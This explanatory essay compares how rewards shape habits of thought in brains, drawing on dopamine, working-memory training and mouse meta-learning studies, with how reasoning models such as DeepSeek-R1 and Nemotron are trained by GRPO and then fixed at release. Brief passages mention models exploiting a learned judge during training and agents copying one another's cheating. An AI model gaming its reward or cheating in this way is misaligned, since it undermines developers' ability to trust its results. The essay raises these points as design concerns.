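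The result also held in only one part of the striatum. In the dorsomedial part, dopamine did not predict which syllables a mouse would use later. This matters for thought because the dorsomedial striatum is roughly the rodent counterpart of the human caudate, where studies of working-memory training tend to find their effects. The dorsomedial striatum does learn from outcomes in other settings. In *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall*, a mouse study from 2025, researchers silenced an area of it while mice were learning to respond to a cue. The mice no longer used what had just happened in one trial to improve on the next. Silencing had the same effect when they had to learn to tell two images apart, but not when they only had to detect one. So the region may reinforce choices that depend on a cue or a context, and such choices are closer to what gating requires than a spontaneous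 turn or pause is.

### Training working memory in people

Karolinska Institutet's *Transfer of learning traced to areas of the brain* summarises an influential 2008 training study by Erika Dahlin and colleagues, and Bäckman and Nyberg's *Dopamine and training-related working-memory improvement* (2013) describes it in more detail. Adults aged 20 to 30 and adults over 65 practised updating their working memory three times a week for five weeks. In the main task, letters appeared one after another until the sequence suddenly stopped, and the volunteers had to recall the last four. This meant replacing an old letter with each new one, and Trutti's group found activity in the striatum during this kind of replacement.

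Both groups improved a great deal, although the older adults finished no higher than the younger ones had been early in training. The younger adults also improved on 3-back, a task they had not practised, in which a person sees a series of numbers and says whether each matches the one three places earlier. They did not improve on the Stroop task, which requires suppressing a response but no updating. The younger adults still showed the benefit on 3-back when tested again 18 months later, while the older adults never showed it.

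In brain scans of the younger group, the letter task and 3-back both activated the left striatum before training and activated it more strongly afterwards. In the older group, training increased striatal activity during the letter task but not during 3-back. Dahlin's group concluded that training on one task can help with another if both rely on the same part of the brain and training changes how that part responds in both.

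Several of the same researchers repeated the training, this time using positron emission tomography (PET) to look for dopamine itself. They injected raclopride, a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for D2 receptors, so less bound tracer implies more dopamine. They trained ten young men, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Brain training increases dopamine release* (2011). The letter task already triggered dopamine release in the caudate before training, and markedly more afterwards.

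Bäckman, Waris and colleagues (2017) only partly replicated these results in *Increased dopamine release after working-memory updating training*. They randomly assigned 28 young men to five weeks of training or to none. Accuracy on the letter task rose from 52% to 83% in the trained group and from 48% to 56% in the untrained group. Dopamine release again increased in the left striatum, but the strongest effect was in a different place, and the change at the original location was not statistically significant. The earlier benefit on 3-back did not reappear. Both groups gained about 12 percentage points, so having taken the test before accounts for the improvement. Yet the trained men released more dopamine during 3-back than they had before training. Bäckman and colleagues suggest that increased release may be necessary, but not sufficient, for the benefit of training to carry over to another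 task. They add that the men were already good at 3-back, and that PET studies as small as theirs can easily miss a modest effect.

A control group that does nothing is also a weak comparison for people who train for five weeks. In *Transfer after Working Memory Updating Training*, Waris, Soveri and Laine (2015) had their control group play commercial computer games for the same length of time as the training group trained. Among the 31 young adults, those who trained their working memory improved more on untrained tasks, especially on an n-back task (3-back is one version). In *Nearest transfer effects of working memory training*, Linares, Borella and colleagues (2019) found benefits only in some tasks with the same structure as the practised ones, and none in fluid intelligence. They suspect that people had learned a strategy suited to the task. *Transfer after Dual n-Back Training Depends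 on Striatal Activation Change* also argues against a general improvement in working memory.

If the gating account is right, we should expect narrow benefits, since a student who learns to check units in physics has not acquired a bigger memory. However, these studies are limited as evidence for reinforcement because they did not vary reward. The volunteers could presumably tell when they were doing well, and the tasks became harder as they improved, but no group practised the same gating without that sense of success.

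PET is also far too slow to detect the brief bursts and dips in dopamine that would train a gate, since it gave a single measurement for the whole 25-minute letter task. More dopamine after training could mean that dopamine taught the skill, or equally that a brain which has become good at updating releases more dopamine when it updates. Bäckman and Nyberg cite two further findings as evidence for a connection, though neither shows which came first. Older adults whose caudate activity increased most also gained most from training, and people with certain variants of dopamine-related genes benefit more than others.

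### Strategies that carry over

Some studies have tested whether people learn strategies. Bhandari and Badre (2018) found that people who had learned a gating policy in one working-memory task carried it over to a new one. Falk Lieder and colleagues have studied planning. In some of their experiments, people choose a route through a map of hidden gains and losses and have to click on a location to see its value, so researchers can see from the clicks how they plan. With experience of the results, people tend to shift towards ways of planning that earn more. Here reward does appear to change how people think, which the training studies never tested. But these experiments infer the change from behaviour over short periods, and a person who consciously works out a better method would produce much the same clicks as one whose gates had changed through dopamine.

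*Learning to use workingem memory* models rats in a maze and suggests why a gating policy might outlast the task in which an animal learned it. Rats that had learned one rule needed fewer trials to learn its reverse. The model has two learners, one for choosing what to store in memory and one for choosing which way to turn. The turn comes just before the reward, but most decisions about memory come earlier, so their eligibility traces have almost vanished when the reward arrives. (In the version that fitted the rats best, the trace decay parameter was 0.03, which leaves about 3% of a trace after one step.) When the rule reverses, the errors therefore mostly retrain the turn, and the rat keeps its policy for what to remember.

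The same arithmetic makes a learner's bad habits harder to correct. If an early decision about what to keep in mind receives only a small share of the error, a person could frame problems in an unhelpful way for years, changing their answers but rarely the framing.

### Neurofeedback

Neurofeedback shows people a live measure of their own brain activity and encourages them to change it. It is the nearest thing to rewarding a person's inner state. In some experiments, participants know what they are controlling, for instance because they see activity in one brain area displayed as a thermometer. In others, they play a video game without knowing that its difficulty or score depends on their brain activity. If people learn without knowing this, they are very unlikely to have reasoned their way to the right state, and reinforcement becomes a more natural explanation.

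Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues (2024) review the field and its problems in *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation*. Many participants never learn to control the signal. When they do, the expected changes in behaviour or symptoms do not always follow, and those that appear typically fade. Researchers often attribute this to short training, and they may be right. But deliberately reinforcing brain states usually produces no lasting change in behaviour, so this work does little to support the idea that ordinary rewards permanently change thinking.

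Timing may be part of the problem. In a brain scanner, the change in blood oxygen begins about a second after the neural activity and peaks after about six, and computing the feedback adds more delay. By then the eligibility trace that Yagishita's group measured would probably have faded. But in one experiment where people used mental imagery, feedback after about 20 seconds worked better than continuous feedback. Sitaram and colleagues report the explanation that a constantly changing display interferes with the imagery. Success with a delay that long also suggests that people remember what they were imagining and deliberately try it again, which is the second of the two ways around delay that Herd and colleagues describe. That would be learning from reward, but it would rely heavily on working memory.

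The evidence from animals for a reinforcement mechanism is better. The review notes that inhibiting the basal ganglia can prevent rodents from learning this kind of control. It also reports that animals can often learn within a session when they reuse patterns of activity their brains can already produce, but usually need several days to form new ones. Adults may likewise pick up a new habit of thought more quickly and easily when it recombines familiar steps.

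### What "throughout life" would require

The longest follow-up in any of these studies tested young adults' memory 18 months after Dahlin's training ended. It shows that a benefit lasted, but not whether reward kept adding to it. The mouse experiments covered only days. None of these studies traced a change in the gating of a specific thought to a reward and then tracked that change for years. The claim that brains reinforce their own thinking throughout life therefore depends on combining several shorter-term findings and assuming that a mechanism observed over days or weeks in adults keeps working for decades.

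Experiments with older adults give that assumption some support. *Activating Developmental Reserve Capacity Via Cognitive Training or Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review of research on ageing, concludes that younger and older adults make similar immediate gains from working-memory training. Some evidence suggests that older people keep those gains for months. *Neural correlates of working memory training* also presents its results as evidence of plasticity in older adults. People over 65 can evidently still learn to use working memory better.

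The review describes the spread of learning to other tasks as reduced or absent in older adults. Bäckman and Nyberg suggest that marked losses in the structure of the striatum and in the efficiency of its dopamine signalling may limit both how much older people gain and how widely the gain applies. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because most of the evidence compares different people at different ages. A 70-year-old today also had a different education from a 25-year-old, and has had far more practice at thinking in particular ways.

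Past practice may matter as much as dopamine. In the 2025 mouse study, silencing the striatum stopped the animals from learning but left them able to perform a task they had already mastered. A well-learned skill may therefore persist without the circuit that first reinforced it, and perhaps without much further reinforcement. That would fit Soni and Frank's view that adults mostly fine-tune the gating habits they formed in childhood. A 60-year-old physicist who always checks the units may be relying on synapses that changed at 19 and have needed little correction since.

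## How a reasoning model is reinforced in batches and then fixed

A reasoning model relies on old learning even more than the 60-year-old physicist does, because its weights usually stop changing before anyone uses it. Before they stop, developers put the model through many rounds of reinforcement. The best-documented early case is the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who thinks R1 may have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models.

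### One training step

DeepSeek's engineers made a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model trained to predict text, without first training the model on examples of good reasoning.

Each training step uses 32 questions. The model writes 16 separate answers to each one, 512 in all. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random, according to its probabilities. Every answer has a chain of thought followed by a final result. The engineers rewarded this format but did not prescribe what the chain of thought should contain.

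A program then scores the answers. For a maths problem, it compares the final result with an answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, it runs the code on a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct. It also avoided using a neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems, since the model being trained might learn to exploit the network's weaknesses.

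Next, the software turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an answer did than the others to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, G is the number of answers to the question, and std is the standard deviation of their scores. The group's mean score serves as the expected reward, so the numerator is a kind of reward prediction error. The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) because it compares each answer's score with those of its group.

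Finally, gradient descent changes the weights. The software works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the probability of every token the model wrote. It then moves all the weights slightly, so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Leaving out some safeguards, it tries to increase the average of

A_i × π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q),

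where q is the question, o_i is the answer and π_old is the policy that wrote it. The safeguards limit how much the update can gain by pushing this ratio up or down, and add a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also became longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it rechecked its work. DeepSeek had rewarded correct results, not rechecking itself, and the ways of thinking that led to those results became more frequent. Reinforcement before release can therefore change which thoughts a model selects, much as reward does in a brain according to the gating account.

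### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model tries a physics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Now suppose that four of the eight attempts checked the units, including both correct ones. To follow the effect on this habit, imagine that a single weight w sets the probability of checking, by the same formula as the student's gate, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w)). Let a_i be 1 if attempt i checked the units and 0 if it did not. The update is then

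Δw = α × average of [A_i × (a_i − p)].

With w = 0, p = 0.5 and a learning rate α of 0.2, the average is 0.289, so the weight rises to 0.058 and the probability of checking units rises from 0.5 to about 0.514. The two successes and the four failures that skipped the check raised the probability, while the two failures that checked the units lowered it.

Those two attempts may have failed only because of a multiplication error several lines later. But every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the useful check gets −0.58 along with the error. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a review of related training methods, lists this credit-assignment problem as one of GRPO's limitations. The same problem occurred with the gates in Soni and Frank's networks. With enough attempts, useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, so much of the misplaced credit cancels out.

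A critic could help by predicting, partway through an answer, how likely it is to succeed. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) use one. DeepSeek dropped it partly because a critic is usually about as large as the model, and partly because the model may later reverse what it wrote early in a long chain of thought, which makes early predictions unreliable. In DeepSeek's own comparison on maths problems, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so the critic's main drawback was the extra memory and computation it needed. Without a critic, the model is rewarded only after its final answer and has no equivalent of the student's small burst of dopamine on noticing a mismatch in the units.

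If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if it used to solve such problems easily, whereas a student who expected to succeed would get a negative prediction error. Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write olympiad proofs, keeping only problems it had solved in one, two or three of four tries. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating about one and a half times as many answers as needed and discarding groups whose scores are all equal.

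Some recent training runs, including those in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example would then be +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing gives a rare success more weight. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 with the division and +0.875 without it.

### Larger batches in 2026

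The chipmaker NVIDIA used the same basic loop to train the model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). In the main stage, each update uses 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, for a total of 4,096 answers, eight times R1-Zero's batch. The prompts come from 21 training environments in areas such as maths, code, safety and long documents. NVIDIA's engineers mix all of them because training on one alone made the model much worse at others. In a later stage, the model edits an isolated copy of a software project and is rewarded if the resulting code passes tests.

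To save time, some of NVIDIA's machines generate answers continuously while others calculate updates to the model's weights. The generating machines receive new weights as soon as these are ready, sometimes in the middle of an answer, so two versions of the model may each produce part of one chain of thought. During training, a model's weights can therefore change while it is "thinking", which doesn't normally happen during use.

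Other projects use batches of similar size. Moshkov and colleagues used 2,048 answers per update, and the main reinforcement stage in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used 8,192. The number of updates varies more widely. *QUEST* (2026) trained a web research agent with only 320, starting from a model that had already learned from examples.

The released model may have learned some of its habits by copying other models that were trained with rewards, rather than from rewards of its own. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now uses GRPO to train specialist models in areas such as maths and coding. A single final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities that more than ten of these specialists give for those answers.

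### Two meanings of "online"

Engineers often call this kind of training online because the model generates its own training data as it trains. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, stresses that the updated model writes the answers for the next batch. Data is on-policy if the exact version being trained wrote it.

Training runs differ in how old the answers are by the time the model learns from them. The machines writing answers for NVIDIA could be at most one update behind, while Moshkov and colleagues discarded answers more than four updates old. DeepSeek collected 8,192 answers at a time for R1-Zero and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the answers came from a model 15 updates old. An experiment in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) used only four rounds of answers for 4,096 updates.

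"Online" can also mean learning from what happens while people use the model. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, use it this way, and they call the usual approach offline because it discards the experience a model gains after release. By the engineers' definition, a model could train online for months without learning anything from a user. For a comparison with brains, learning from rewards met during use is the meaning that matters, and standard training does not include it. (Neither meaning requires an update after every single experience, which is the usual contrast between online and batch learning.)

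### From checkpoint to conversation

During training, engineers regularly save checkpoints, and they do not always release the last one. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes a robot planner that went through nine rounds of reinforcement. Its developers chose the checkpoint from the sixth round, using test situations kept out of training.

Neighbouring checkpoints can differ a great deal. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that one checkpoint of a model with 3.7 billion weights scored about 28 percentage points lower than before on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 points lower on school maths. The usual measure of training error had shown no sign of a problem, and the model had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. This happened before the reinforcement stage, while the model was still learning from large amounts of text, but it shows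 why developers test the exact copy they plan to release.

The developers may then compress the chosen checkpoint. NVIDIA, for example, stores many of Nemotron 3 Super's weights at lower precision. This makes the model cheaper to run, and it had little effect on test scores. The company running the model loads copies onto many servers, and every conversation with that version uses the same weights.

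Much still changes during a conversation. Each new token produces new activity in the network, and the server caches some of it to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every token. The context also grows, but not everything stays in it. In an ordinary chat with DeepSeek-V4, the system drops the earlier chains of thought when the user sends a new message and keeps only the visible answers. When the model uses tools, the system keeps the reasoning too, so the model does not have to work out its plan again.

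The company can also replace the whole checkpoint with a later version. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used models to simulate survey answers, warns that commercial models may change this way, while researchers can download an open model and run the same copy indefinitely. Names can also be misleading, as the researchers training Nemotron 3.5 Super found when two versions with almost identical names gave noticeably different probabilities to the same text because their weights were different. A user who thinks a chatbot has changed since last month may be right, but that does not mean it learned from their conversations.

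### Why developers fix the weights

Nothing in the update rule requires training to stop at release. Developers could keep running it, and they have several reasons not to.

One reason to keep the weights fixed is safety testing. If the weights change after the tests, the results describe an earlier version of the model. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Small updates don't necessarily invalidate every result, but someone would have to establish how much the weights could change before the results stopped being valid.

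Updates can also make a model worse. Malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning users could gradually make it forget earlier training. Even under close supervision, training sometimes goes wrong. While training K2-Horizon's largest model on text, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually after a sudden jump in the model's errors. The longest rollback undid 4,217 steps. If a million users were changing the weights through their chats, choosing a safe point to return to would be harder, because going back would also erase anything useful the model had learned since.

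Training and storage costs also matter. Moshkov and colleagues trained their olympiad model on 272 machines, each with four graphics processors. Some machines generated answers, some graded them, and others updated the weights. A company that gave every user a private copy of that model would need about 550 gigabytes of storage per user at one byte per weight, though it would need much less if it stored only a small set of changes for each user.

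Changing shared weights in response to one person's conversations would also put privacy at risk, because private details could turn up in someone else's chat. Companies can train on conversations with permission, and DeepSeek took some of the prompts for its helpfulness training from users who had explicitly agreed to this. But agreeing to let a conversation be used in a later training run, after there has been time to filter it, is different from letting it change a public model immediately.

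Finally, GRPO needs a score and several attempts at the same task, which ordinary use often doesn't provide. Dong and colleagues point out that a deployed model usually gets text in response, such as an error message or a description of what happened, rather than a number. The company's training servers also usually cannot reach the user's systems to try the task again.

Sharing one model among many users makes some of these problems worse. If each user had a private copy, a malicious user would mostly harm their own model, and the risk of leaking one customer's details to another would be much smaller. Developers would still need to test, though, and probably test more, because they would be responsible for millions of slightly different models.

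### The student and the model compared

In a brain, the reward has to arrive before the eligibility trace fades, which took about two seconds in the striatal cells that Yagishita's group studied. Training software has no such limit because it keeps the whole answer and the probability of each token. A score that comes after tens of thousands of tokens therefore affects the first token as strongly as the last. After release, however, the model is much less able than a student to learn from feedback. A user's praise doesn't change the weights at the time, and can affect only a later version if the company uses the conversation for training. Even at Cursor, where models do learn from users, the production cycle takes about five hours.

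According to the three-factor rule, a student can learn something from one problem, whereas R1-Zero used 512 answers for each update. A student who solved 20 problems a day would need about 730 years to make as many attempts as R1-Zero made in training. The model can also try the same problem 16 times from exactly the same starting point, which a student can't do because they remember earlier attempts. Since the model has no memory of its other tries, differences in the results must come from what it wrote each time.

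The source of the reward differs too. Developers choose the problems and the checker, although models are doing more of the scoring. For tasks that a simple program cannot check, DeepSeek-V4 scores answers itself, guided by written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to answer. When training R1, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit the judge. When a teacher praises a student, the student's own brain determines how rewarding the praise is, through the mostly hardwired system that Byrnes describes and through what the student has come to expect, so a student who doesn't care about the teacher's opinion may learn little from it.

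When the student learns to check units, only the student's brain changes, and a classmate has to learn the habit independently. In training, thousands of attempts by copies of a model update one set of weights, so every user of the released version benefits from what any of those copies learned. After release, the model may take part in millions of conversations, but a correction in one of them does not change any copy's weights, including those of the copy that made the mistake.

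## Learning from reward while connections stay fixed

A network can learn from reward without changing its weights if earlier training has prepared it. In meta-reinforcement learning, slow learning changes the connections over many sessions until the network can learn quickly from each new reward through its activity alone. Based on simulations, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex works this way. If it does, some of what looks like lifelong reinforcement in a brain is more like a language model adapting within one conversation than like training a new model.

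### How activity can learn

In the worked example of the student who checks units, the expected reward V moved by 0.2 × (r − V) after every outcome. A brain could do this by changing a synapse. It could also hold V as the activity h of a group of neurons that excite one another:

h(new) = 0.8 × h(old) + 0.2 × r

The group passes 80% of its activity back to itself and adds 20% of the latest reward. If h starts at 0.5, two rewards followed by a failure change it to 0.6, 0.68 and then 0.544, the same values as in the student's table. But the two connection strengths, 0.8 and 0.2, never change. Nobody could tell from the student's behaviour alone which mechanism was at work.

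The slow learning sets those two strengths. If teachers often change what they praise, it helps to give the latest reward more weight, perhaps 0.5, and let older ones fade faster. If they rarely change, 0.1 may be better. A student needs experience with many teachers to learn which weighting works better, but can then adjust to the next teacher with no further change in the connections. The drawback is that anything that resets the network erases h.

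### Blocking synaptic change in mice

In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) studied mice and separated learning that changes connections from learning that happens while connections stay fixed. Before this study, there was little evidence that real brains learn in the second way. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

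The mice chose between two spouts by licking left or right. Before each choice, a computer loaded water into each spout with a set probability, either 60% for one side and 10% for the other, or 52.5% and 17.5%. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the mouse licked it. The odds changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials, so a mouse had to keep track of which side had recently given water more often. The mice got better at this over weeks of daily sessions.

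The team trained five simulated networks on the same task, keeping each network's weights fixed during a session of 500 trials and updating them only at the end. The odds shifted several times within a session, so the updates came too late to help with any particular shift. Instead, the networks learned to track rewards in their activity. Unlike the mice, they also exploited the fact that a spout becomes more likely to hold water the longer it goes untried.

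To test whether mice also divide the work this way, the researchers inhibited CaMKII, an enzyme that many synapses need in order to strengthen. They gave orbitofrontal neurons a protein that inhibits CaMKII under blue light. In slices of brain tissue, the light stopped dendritic spines from growing. According to earlier work, it does not change synapses that have already strengthened. Five mice received the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 training sessions. Five control littermates lacked the inhibitor.

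The two groups performed alike for the first five sessions. After that, the treated mice learned more slowly than the controls, both to choose the better side and to base their choices on recent rewards. The treated mice's neurons still fired normally after the 30 sessions, so damage from the treatment is unlikely to explain the difference.

Five other mice with the inhibitor learned the task without the light. Once these mice were experts, the researchers switched the light on in every second session, which kept synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex from strengthening in the usual way. The light made no detectable difference, and the mice still followed the shifting odds from trial to trial.

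In six expert mice, the team silenced the orbitofrontal cortex before about 13% of choices, picked at random. On those trials, the mice largely stopped using their reward history and fell back on a habitual preference for one side. Synaptic change in this area was therefore important for learning how to follow rewards, but following them from trial to trial depended on the area's activity.

### How far the mouse result reaches

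The argument depends mostly on the expert mice, in which the inhibitor had no detectable effect. With only five animals, the experiment could have missed a small one. The inhibitor also acts on only one form of plasticity. Hattori and colleagues say that changes that don't need CaMKII, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases, may have contributed.

A bigger gap is that the light reached only the orbitofrontal cortex. Synapses in the striatum, where the learning happens according to gating accounts, could still change after every reward. The trial-by-trial learning could have happened there, using information from the orbitofrontal cortex. The 2025 mouse study described earlier gives some reason to suspect this, since silencing part of the striatum stopped the mice from using one trial to improve on the next.

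The short duration of the silencing effect supports the same conclusion. It lasted for a single choice, and on the following trials the mice mostly went back to using their reward history. If the running record of rewards had existed only as activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, silencing the area between trials should have erased it. Some record apparently survived, either in the activity of other regions or in synapses. Hattori and colleagues expect other areas to help maintain and update values.

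### Rats that learn a rule about rewards

A more recent experiment recorded how such slow learning changes prefrontal activity. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, trained four rats in a maze with three patches, each with two places to find a reward. At first, the rats could do well by returning to whichever patch had given the most reward. Then the researchers made the odds of reward in a patch fall as a rat kept using it and recover once the rat went to another patch.

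Under this rule, a recent reward is no longer a good reason to stay. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials, and over several days all four changed strategy. They used the best patch, briefly visited a poorer one, and returned to the best, often even when the poorer one had just rewarded them. A simple learner that raises the value of whichever patch just rewarded it would have stayed at the poorer one.

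Early in training, a reward and a missed reward pushed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex in opposite directions. Late in training, as a patch became depleted, the activity moved towards the state associated with leaving, whether or not the last visit had been rewarded. It also reset while the rat travelled to the next patch, before the rat could know whether it would find anything there. On average, the strength of single neurons' value signals hardly changed, so the difference lay in how the population's activity unfolded over time.

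Meta-reinforcement learning predicts this, because experience had changed how the network responds to a reward. But Sun and colleagues recorded activity without blocking plasticity, so we cannot tell from their data whether synapses stayed fixed during a session.

Together, the two experiments weaken the simple contrast between a brain that rewires itself after every reward and a model that cannot. A student who works out within one lesson that a new physics teacher cares about units may be doing much the same as the expert mice. Years of school have shaped the synapses that let the student adjust, but the adjustment itself may need little or no change in them. It counts as lifelong reinforcement, in the sense of the five properties, only if some effect lasts after the lesson.

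### Training a network to imitate a learner

A language model's context window can serve as h, since each new attempt and its result become part of the input for the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines in-context reinforcement learning as finding the right answer through a growing record of situations, actions and rewards that the model has produced. It calls this reinforcement learning "apparent", and researchers dispute whether the model is actually doing reinforcement learning.

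In 2022 Laskin and colleagues tried to train this ability directly, with a method called Algorithm Distillation. They recorded the whole history of a reinforcement learning program, from its first attempts to its later skill, rather than only an expert's behaviour as in ordinary imitation learning. They used this history to train a network of the kind used in language models to predict each next action. What a half-trained learner does next depends on what it has learned so far, so the earlier history helps to predict it. The researchers then froze the network's weights and gave it new tasks of a similar kind. Its behaviour improved as its own attempts accumulated in the context.

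Steven Byrnes doubts that such networks have learned how to learn. Suppose someone watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, and then wins on the second try. The observer has learned to beat that opponent, which is much less interesting than learning how to improve at games. The tasks in Algorithm Distillation were simple and similar, so a network could do well by recognising which familiar task it faced. Byrnes suggests cutting off the training histories while the original learner is still improving. A network that had learned the learning method should then outperform anything it had seen. Byrnes knows of no convincing demonstration of that, though one reader reported a small network that imitated a gambling strategy over 50 steps and went on learning correctly for 100.

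Hattori's simulated networks avoid part of this objection because they weren't trained to copy another learner. Reward shaped their weights between sessions. Within each session, their weights stayed fixed and they still learned from reward, but they learned only one kind of thing, which side was currently being rewarded.

### Gradient descent inside a context window

Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how a fixed network could imitate weight updates. Suppose the context contains examples that pair an input x with an output y, and the network has to predict y for a new input x*. A simple learner would predict W × x*, starting with W = 0. One step of gradient descent on the examples changes W to η × the average of (y_i × x_i), where η is the learning rate. Its prediction is then

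η × average of (y_i × x_i × x*).

Each example's answer counts in proportion to how well its input matches the new input. Attention, an operation in language models, works similarly. It compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from them according to how well they match. A layer of attention can therefore give the prediction that a weight update would have given.

Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the correct answer for a new input of 3 is 6. With a learning rate of 0.2, one layer predicts 3. A second layer can perform another step toward 6 and predict 4.5, and a third reaches 5.25.

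The main limitation is that each step takes about one layer, so a model with 100 layers could imitate only about 100 steps in a single pass, however many examples its context held. The construction also relied on a simplified form of attention and on regression problems like this one, so a language model trained on ordinary text may do something quite different. The examples also contain correct answers, while a reward only measures how good the learner's own attempt was.

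Demircan and colleagues found something closer to reward learning in Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. While the model played simple games for reward, some features of its internal activity closely matched the prediction errors of temporal difference learning, the method behind the V(next) − V(now) formula. Altering those features disrupted the model's estimates of value. The model had been trained to predict text, and nobody had built such a signal into it. However, a signal like this can have little influence on what a model does in harder tasks.

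### What a reward in the context changes

*TR-ICRL* (2026) summarizes the optimistic reading of Song and colleagues (2025), that language models can refine their strategies in many areas when given their past attempts and scores. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores caused the improvement.

The researchers had Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, try the same tasks repeatedly. Two sets were programming problems, which the model attempted 50 times each, and the third was a text-based simulation of school science experiments, which it attempted ten times. The prompt showed up to ten earlier attempts with their scores. The model did better than when it started afresh each time, as the optimistic reading predicts.

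The researchers then gave the model false scores. When they reversed the scale, so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst, the model still did clearly better than with no record. It did about as well with random scores, or with no scores, as it did with true ones.

Kwon and colleagues examined how the model used its record by sampling 500 new answers to each programming problem under several conditions and counting how often it repeated a particular earlier attempt.

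| What the model saw | Repeated its worst attempt | Repeated its best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True scores, except for a reversed score on this attempt | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, with this attempt moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The scores do push in the right direction. A true score makes the model a little less likely to repeat its worst attempt and a little more likely to repeat its best. But seeing a bad attempt with its bad score still leaves the model over three times as likely to repeat it as never having seen it. In GRPO, a below-average score makes an answer less likely. In this experiment, the model tended to copy whatever was in front of it, and moving the best attempt to the end of the list mattered far more than its score. An explicit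 instruction to try something different barely reduced the copying. (The same tendency matters for safety when agents can see one another cheat.)

The team also tested six models with a fixed set of earlier attempts, which gave 360 combinations of model and problem. The attempts did not help in 213 of them. In 133 they helped, but true scores did no better than false ones, and in only 14 true scores beat both random and reversed scores. This count probably makes the models look less responsive to reward than they are, because ties counted against the true scores. If the three kinds of scores had differed only by luck and never tied, true scores would have come first in about a third of the 147 cases where the attempts helped, or 49. There must have been many ties, perhaps on problems that a model solved under every condition.

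The study did not include the largest models or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. Qwen had to reply with only code or a single action, so it had little opportunity to work out in writing why an attempt had failed. Three of the other models did reason before answering, but they responded to true scores in at most two of 30 problems on each test.

When the researchers replaced the raw attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the model instead repeated its old attempts less often than if it had never seen them. A user who tells a chatbot that it forgot to check the units is giving it a similar summary. The chatbot does improve for the rest of the chat, but it does so by understanding a sentence, which is little evidence of whether it could have learned the same thing from a mark out of ten.

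### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's main argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* concerns how much learning a network with fixed weights can hold in its activity, so it would apply even to a model that read its scores perfectly.

Suppose a reinforcement learning program starts from random weights and improves at the video game Breakout over a million updates. A network like a language model is trained to imitate the program throughout this process, and its weights are then fixed. Byrnes says the imitator would not keep improving over the next ten million moves as the original program would, even if every move fit into its context. To do so, it would have to reproduce in its activity the effect of millions of successive weight changes, each building on the ones before. Byrnes accepts von Oswald's result for a small number of steps but thinks the gap between that and millions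 is too large to close in practice.

Two thought experiments extend this to language models. In one, brilliant people live sealed off from the world for 100 years. Byrnes expects them to emerge with whole new fields of knowledge, since humanity invented language, mathematics and science without anyone supplying it with training data. In the other, the sealed group is a data centre full of language models with fixed weights, which Byrnes thinks would achieve nothing comparable. Over a single minute the models might keep up, because people also learn very little in a minute. One reader objected that humanity was never sealed off, as its senses kept bringing in new data. That is fair as history, but a data centre could also run experiments on its own computers, so the comparison need not deprive the models of data.

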